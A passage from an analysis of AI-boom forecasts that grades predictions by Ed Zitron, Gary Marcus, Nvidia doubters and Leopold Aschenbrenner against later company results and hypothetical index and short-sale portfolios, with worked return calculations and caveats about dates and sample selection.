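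*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2023) examines about 29,000 people who gave advice on StockTwits, a social network for traders. Judged by the abnormal returns that followed their posts, 28% were skilled, and their advice earned about 2.6% a month. Another 16% gave advice that on average neither gained nor lost. The remaining 56% gave advice that lost about 2.3% a month, or about 24% a year. They had more followers than the skilled group, apparently because they recommended whatever had recently gone up, which is also what many small investors want to buy. The size of an AI commentator's audience is therefore a bad guide to the quality of their advice.

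### Funds that sell a theme

An investor can also follow a forecast by buying a fund built around it. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023) studied American exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Funds that tracked a broad index did about as well as their risk implied. Specialised funds, which track an industry or a fashionable theme, lost about 30% over their first five years after adjusting for risk, or roughly 7% a year.

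Fees explain little of this. A theme attracts attention after its shares have risen, so fund companies launch products when demand is strong, and the products buy shares that are already expensive.

AI funds are an awkward case because investors' enthusiasm for AI returned. Global X Robotics & Artificial Intelligence, one of the oldest, opened in September 2016, gained about 58% in 2017 and lost about 28% in 2018. The excitement over ChatGPT did not come until 2023. Even then, the fund gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024 together, slightly less than the S&P 500 with dividends, although Nvidia was one of its main holdings.

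The fund's first two full years show why the money-weighted return matters. The fund was small at the start of 2017 and held well over $1 billion soon after the year ended. Suppose, in round numbers, that investors had $100 million in it on 1 January 2017 and added $1.5 billion on 31 December.

A dollar left in for both years: 1.58 × 0.72 = $1.14

All investors together: (100 × 1.58 + 1,500) × 0.72 = $1,194 million, after paying in $1,600 million

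The fund could truthfully have advertised its time-weighted gain of 14% over two years, even though its investors as a group lost about $406 million, a money-weighted return of about −24% a year.

Morningstar found a smaller gap of the same kind across thematic funds in general, which returned about 7.3% a year over the five years to June 2023 while the average dollar invested in them earned about 2.4%. Investors who joined Situational Awareness just before its crash had the same problem with a much more volatile fund.

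### Ed Zitron's predictions

The commentator with the best-documented record is a sceptic, Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, which reportedly has about 80,000 subscribers. He first argued that AI was a bubble in March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu graded Zitron's predictions, having earlier graded those of famous futurists and found them mostly wrong.

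For the futurists, Luu had read whole books and stopped when the author began to repeat earlier predictions. Zitron repeats himself so much that this method would have ended after a handful of predictions. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without steering it towards right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, which were generally ones ChatGPT would have marked as failures, as well as forecasts that nobody could prove false or that had not yet come due.

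In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this claim with the companies' operating profits by calendar year.

| Company | Revenue 2024 | Revenue 2025 | First half of 2026 | Profit growth 2024 | Profit growth 2025 | Profit growth, first half of 2026 |
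|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165bn (+22%) | $201bn (+22%) | $117bn (+30%) | +48% | +20% | +10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350bn (+14%) | $403bn (+15%) | $230bn (+23%) | +33% | +15% | +30% |
| Microsoft | $262bn (+15%) | $305bn (+17%) | $173bn (+18%) | +17% | +21% | +19% |

Revenue growth sped up at all three companies, so the business forecast was badly wrong. Meta's results do fit a far weaker claim than Zitron's, that AI spending would reduce profit margins. Its profit grew more slowly each year while its sales grew faster, and its operating profit fell from about 42% of revenue in 2024 to about 36% in the first half of 2026.

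Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of the year was so unrealistic that Sundar Pichai should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu points out that this criticism contradicted Zitron's own account of Google as desperate enough to put AI into every product, since such a company could raise its user numbers at will.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two more items from the review. Zitron thought the coding company Cursor would have to sell itself cheaply and that even $10 billion was implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite set records in October.

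Luu also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on a spreadsheet in which Zitron tried to reconstruct Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The spreadsheet counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Zitron calculated $3.6 billion and suspected that Anthropic's figures were wrong, but the figures agree once the spreadsheet's errors are fixed.

Luu's review is good evidence that Zitron's confident, dated predictions have mostly failed, but weaker evidence of how often he is right. ChatGPT picked the candidates, one person judged them, and Luu expects the post to contain several errors, having written it after four hours' sleep. The filter also removed some predictions that came true, such as Zitron's that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu reasonably left this out because a company that loses money has to do one or the other, but the omission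 lowers the count of successes. Scoring only predictions that have come due also leaves out Zitron's main claim, that the AI companies cannot earn enough to cover their spending commitments. Luu noted that OpenAI had so far met a revenue forecast Zitron had called egregious. News came in early December that OpenAI was well short of its internal target for the fourth quarter.

Zitron does not seem to have answered Luu point by point, but he has changed how he forecasts. Luu quotes him as writing that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he sets out conditions that would burst the bubble but declines to give a strict timeline. On 20 November 2026, with AI shares falling, Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium* that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong".

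Whether the complaint is fair depends on the forecast. If OpenAI fails in 2028, someone who explained in 2025 why its finances could not work will have been right about the business, but anyone who traded on that explanation in 2025 may have run out of money first. Other claims are about the present, such as Zitron's statement in January 2026, cited by Luu, that AI models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". If that was false at the time, OpenAI's later failure would not make it true.

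Zitron was not offering a trading strategy either, and he did not recommend shorting the Nasdaq. In the November essay, he wrote that making money from a bubble takes incredible luck or inside knowledge.

### Gary Marcus and the Nvidia doubters

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised large language models since 2019. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he has warned of a possible bubble since 2023. In August 2025, after the disappointing release of GPT-5 and a fall in technology shares, Marcus told Lichtenberg: "We are off the cliff." He compared the market to the cartoon coyote who runs off the edge and hangs in the air before falling.

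OpenAI had taken in $1 billion in July, and Marcus guessed that it had about half the market, so he put the industry's revenue at about $25 billion a year. Nearly 500 private AI companies were together worth $2.7 trillion, or 108 times that, which he said "just doesn't make sense".

Marcus's calculation was reasonable for August 2025, but revenue has since grown faster than valuations. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. Together that is almost five times Marcus's estimate for the whole industry. The two companies are worth about $3 trillion, or roughly 26 times their revenue, based on OpenAI's last funding round and Anthropic's share price on 4 December. The investors Marcus criticised were paying for future sales, which his measure of current sales left out. It is still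 unclear whether they paid too much, because neither company's revenue covers what it has committed to spend.

The fund managers who doubted Nvidia in February 2024 came closer to giving investment advice. Hogg (2024), in *From ‘Britain’s Warren Buffett’ to market sage Rob Arnott*, collected their views a week after Nvidia had beaten expectations again. Rob Arnott, the founder of Research Affiliates, thought Nvidia's price left no room for disappointment, and that early leaders in a new technology often fail to dominate it five, ten or twenty years later. Jack Ciesielski, an accountant, said that the second companies to enter a market usually win. Terry Smith, who runs the British investment firm Fundsmith, doubted that investors could already tell winners from losers, and did not own Nvidia.

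Nvidia closed at a split-adjusted $79.11 on 29 February 2024, the day Hogg's article appeared. On 6 October 2026 its market value was approaching $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The company has about 24.3 billion shares, so its share price was somewhat below $247. The calculations here use $240.

$100 in Nvidia: 100 × 240 ÷ 79.11 = $303

$100 in the S&P 500: 100 × 7,818.93 ÷ 5,096.27 = $153

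By 5 November, after the worst day for chip shares since 2020, Nvidia stood at about $181.65 and the $100 was still worth about $230. The doubters' choice would have paid off by 4 December only if Nvidia had fallen another 38%, to about $113, which is very unlikely given its rebound in late November.

These calculations test Arnott's remark about the price more than his remark about early leaders. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $22.1 billion at the time of the article to $115.8 billion in its latest report, a little more than fivefold. Its shares only tripled by October, so they had become cheaper relative to sales. The February 2024 price left room for gains because the business grew faster than even enthusiastic buyers had assumed. By Arnott's own time frame, his claim about leadership can't be tested until 2029 at the earliest.

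Smith's record includes real investments, and it is less clear-cut than his remarks suggest. Hogg reports him saying that he owned none of the "Magnificent Seven", the biggest American technology shares, but his main fund held Microsoft and Meta at the time. In 2024 the fund gained 8.9%, compared with 20.8% for the MSCI World index of large companies, measured in pounds. Only part of that gap came from doubting AI, because the fund aimed to buy good companies at sensible prices and Nvidia was one of many shares it left out.

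### Aschenbrenner's essay as a forecast

Optimists should be graded the same way, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the easiest optimistic document to grade because it is full of numbers and dates. His fund's gains and losses are weak evidence of how accurate the essay was because they depended so much on borrowing.

| Forecast in the essay of June 2024 | Due | Position on 4 December 2026 |
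|---|---|---|
| One large company's AI revenue reaches a yearly rate of $100bn | Mid-2026 | Missed: OpenAI about $50bn, Anthropic about $68bn |
| About $500bn a year invested in AI | About 2026 | Met if most data-centre spending counts: Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned at least $510bn |
| Open models find it harder to keep up with closed ones | No date | Doing badly: Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July |
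| AI that can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Open |

Aschenbrenner got the $100 billion figure by extending the trend in OpenAI's revenue, which had been doubling about every six months. If a leading company reached $10 billion early in 2025 and kept doubling at that pace, it would reach about $100 billion in the middle of 2026. He presented this as a naive extrapolation to check whether AI revenue could cover the spending he foresaw.

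The miss looks smaller in time than in dollars. Months after the deadline, the two leading companies had each reached one half to two thirds of the $100 billion target. A company whose revenue doubles every six months is only six months behind when it has reached half its target, but this measure is generous because OpenAI's revenue barely grew in October and November. The two companies' combined revenue exceeds $100 billion, but the essay's forecast was about a single company.

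The essay's investment forecast was more accurate than its revenue forecast. Chipmakers and data-centre builders get paid when AI companies spend, whether or not those companies earn the money back, so an investor who took the essay as a tip to buy Nvidia in June 2024 was betting on the half of the forecast that came true. The revenue shortfall did little harm to such a portfolio until the autumn of 2026, when investors began to ask how the spending would pay for itself.

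### Four portfolios

The portfolios below are simple trades based on four dated statements. Each starts with $100 at the close on the day of the statement, or on the next trading day if the market was shut. The optimist buys the Nasdaq Composite. The cautious sceptic keeps the $100 in cash at 4% a year, and the bold sceptic does the same but also sells $100 of the Nasdaq Composite short and never adjusts the position. The benchmark is $100 in the S&P 500.

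| Commentator | Statement | Start | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron | Essay asking whether AI had peaked | 18 March 2024 | 16,103.45 | 5,149.42 |
| Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness* | 4 June 2024 | 16,857.05 | 5,291.34 |
| Marcus | "We are off the cliff" | 25 August 2025 | 21,449.29 | 6,439.32 |
| Transformer | The bubble will deflate or pop in 2026 | 31 December 2025 | 23,241.99 | 6,845.50 |

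The last statement, from Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), reluctantly agrees with Zitron and calls a crash highly likely. It is the only one of the three sceptical statements with a clear deadline.

The starting figures are the official closing levels for each day. On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.79 and the S&P 500 at 7,818.93, according to Xinhua, and The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) confirms that both were records. The levels for 4 December, 24,186.78 and 7,297.07, also come from Xinhua. For Zitron's statement and the October date, the sums are:

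Nasdaq Composite: 100 × 27,599.79 ÷ 16,103.45 = $171.39

Cash: 100 × 1.04^2.55 = $110.53

Cash and short sale: 110.53 − 71.39 = $39.14

| Statement | What the reader did | 6 October 2026 | 4 December 2026 | S&P 500, 6 October | S&P 500, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron, March 2024 | Held cash | $111 | $111 | $152 | $142 |
| Zitron, March 2024 | Shorted the Nasdaq | $39 | $61 | $152 | $142 |
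| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Bought the Nasdaq | $164 | $143 | $148 | $138 |
| Marcus, August 2025 | Held cash | $104 | $105 | $121 | $113 |
| Marcus, August 2025 | Shorted the Nasdaq | $76 | $92 | $121 | $113 |
| Transformer, end of 2025 | Held cash | $103 | $104 | $114 | $107 |
| Transformer, end of 2025 | Shorted the Nasdaq | $84 | $100 | $114 | $107 |

The figures leave out dividends and trading costs. Dividends would add about 1.3% a year to the return on the S&P 500 and 0.7% to the return on the Nasdaq Composite, and a short seller has to pay them. Trading costs are tiny for someone who trades an index fund once.

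Every sceptical portfolio trailed the benchmark on both dates, and the optimistic one beat it on both. Not all of the short sales were practical. On 6 October, the reader who had shorted after Zitron's essay had $39 of equity in a short position of $171, or 23%. Brokers require 30%, so this reader would have had to add money before the record high or buy back at a loss.

Sceptics did better if they stayed invested and only moved from the Nasdaq Composite to the S&P 500. A reader who believed Marcus and made this move would have had $113.30 by 4 December, against $112.80 in the Nasdaq. The advantage was larger after Transformer's prediction, at $106.60 against $104.10. Both leads appeared only in the autumn, and readers who moved after Zitron's essay were still about $8 behind.

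An investor who followed the sceptics and held cash could still come out ahead. Cash held since Marcus's remark would beat the Nasdaq Composite if the index fell about another 7% from its December level, and cash held since Zitron's essay would beat it after a fall of about 26%.

### How far the dates decide the result

Ending the test on 6 October decides part of the result in advance. The Nasdaq Composite had its highest close ever that day, so anyone who had shorted the index on any earlier day was behind, however good their reasons. Rogelberg (2026), in *Benchmark's Bill Gurley*, reported that Gurley, an investor at the venture capital firm Benchmark, thought in March 2026 that a reset was coming soon. His forecast would fail a test that ended on 6 October, but if the test ran until the end of November, the $8 trillion fall in the S&P 500 would have to count as some support for it.

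The starting date matters as much. Marcus published an essay in August 2023 asking whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. An investor who sold short then would have faced a Nasdaq Composite that had doubled by October 2026, compared with a rise of 29% from the date in the table. The table uses a later statement, which favours Marcus, but the earlier one would be just as easy to defend.

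Optimists can also be unlucky with dates. On the day of the record, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS said she retained "strong conviction in the AI growth story", Xinhua reported. A reader who bought the Nasdaq Composite at that close had lost 12.4% by 4 December. But Hoffmann-Burchardi had also warned that gains were coming from fewer companies and recommended a broadly diversified portfolio. A reader who followed that recommendation by buying the S&P 500 had lost 6.7% over the same period.

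The four portfolios all cover the same boom from different starting points, so they are not four separate tests. All of them were running during 2026, and all depended on whether American technology shares kept rising. If AI shares had crashed in 2025, every sceptical row would look very good, even though the sceptics' reasoning would have been no better.

The gaps are also small compared with ordinary variation in returns. Suppose the Nasdaq Composite typically beats or trails the S&P 500 by about 8 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecast. Over the two and a half years since Aschenbrenner's essay, the typical gap would be 8 × √2.5, or about 13 points. His portfolio led the benchmark by about 11% on 6 October and 4% on 4 December, both within that range. A commentator whose advice added 3 points a year would need (2 × 8 ÷ 3)², or about 28, years of results before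 the lead stood out clearly from chance.

Zitron, Marcus and Aschenbrenner are not a random sample, either. They are worth grading because they became famous, partly for being loud or early. Heer makes a related complaint in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, that the press keeps turning to Zitron for scepticism when more careful critics are available. A sample of quieter sceptics, who worried about valuations and recommended holding slightly more bonds, would probably show smaller errors and losses. So would a sample of forgotten optimists, except for those who bought C3.ai in 2021.

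### A closer match between claim and trade

A stock index is a crude test of scepticism about one company. Meta's revenue is a fair test of the claim that Meta is dying, but it has almost no bearing on whether OpenAI can pay its bills. OpenAI has no listed shares, though Oracle's are a close substitute because its order book depended heavily on OpenAI's promise to buy computing power. In September 2025, days after those orders sent Oracle's shares up 36%, Zitron published *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap*, arguing that OpenAI lacked the money for the deal and Oracle lacked the data centres.

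Oracle closed at $292.18 on 12 September 2025. On 4 December 2026 it was at its lowest in more than three years, according to Xinhua, so it must have been below about $101, where it closed on 12 December 2023. A reader who had sold the shares short would have made:

(292.18 − 101) ÷ 292.18 = at least 65%

The worst closing loss in the first few weeks was about 12%, which would not have triggered a margin call. This sceptical trade beat every portfolio in the table, and it followed directly from a business forecast that Zitron had argued in detail.

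The test is also unfair because the essay was chosen after Oracle's shares had fallen. Someone who wanted the opposite result could choose Zitron's remarks about Cursor, whose buyers paid six times the price he thought implausible. To find out which case is typical, someone would have to list every company Zitron has called doomed and calculate the return on each from the day he did so.
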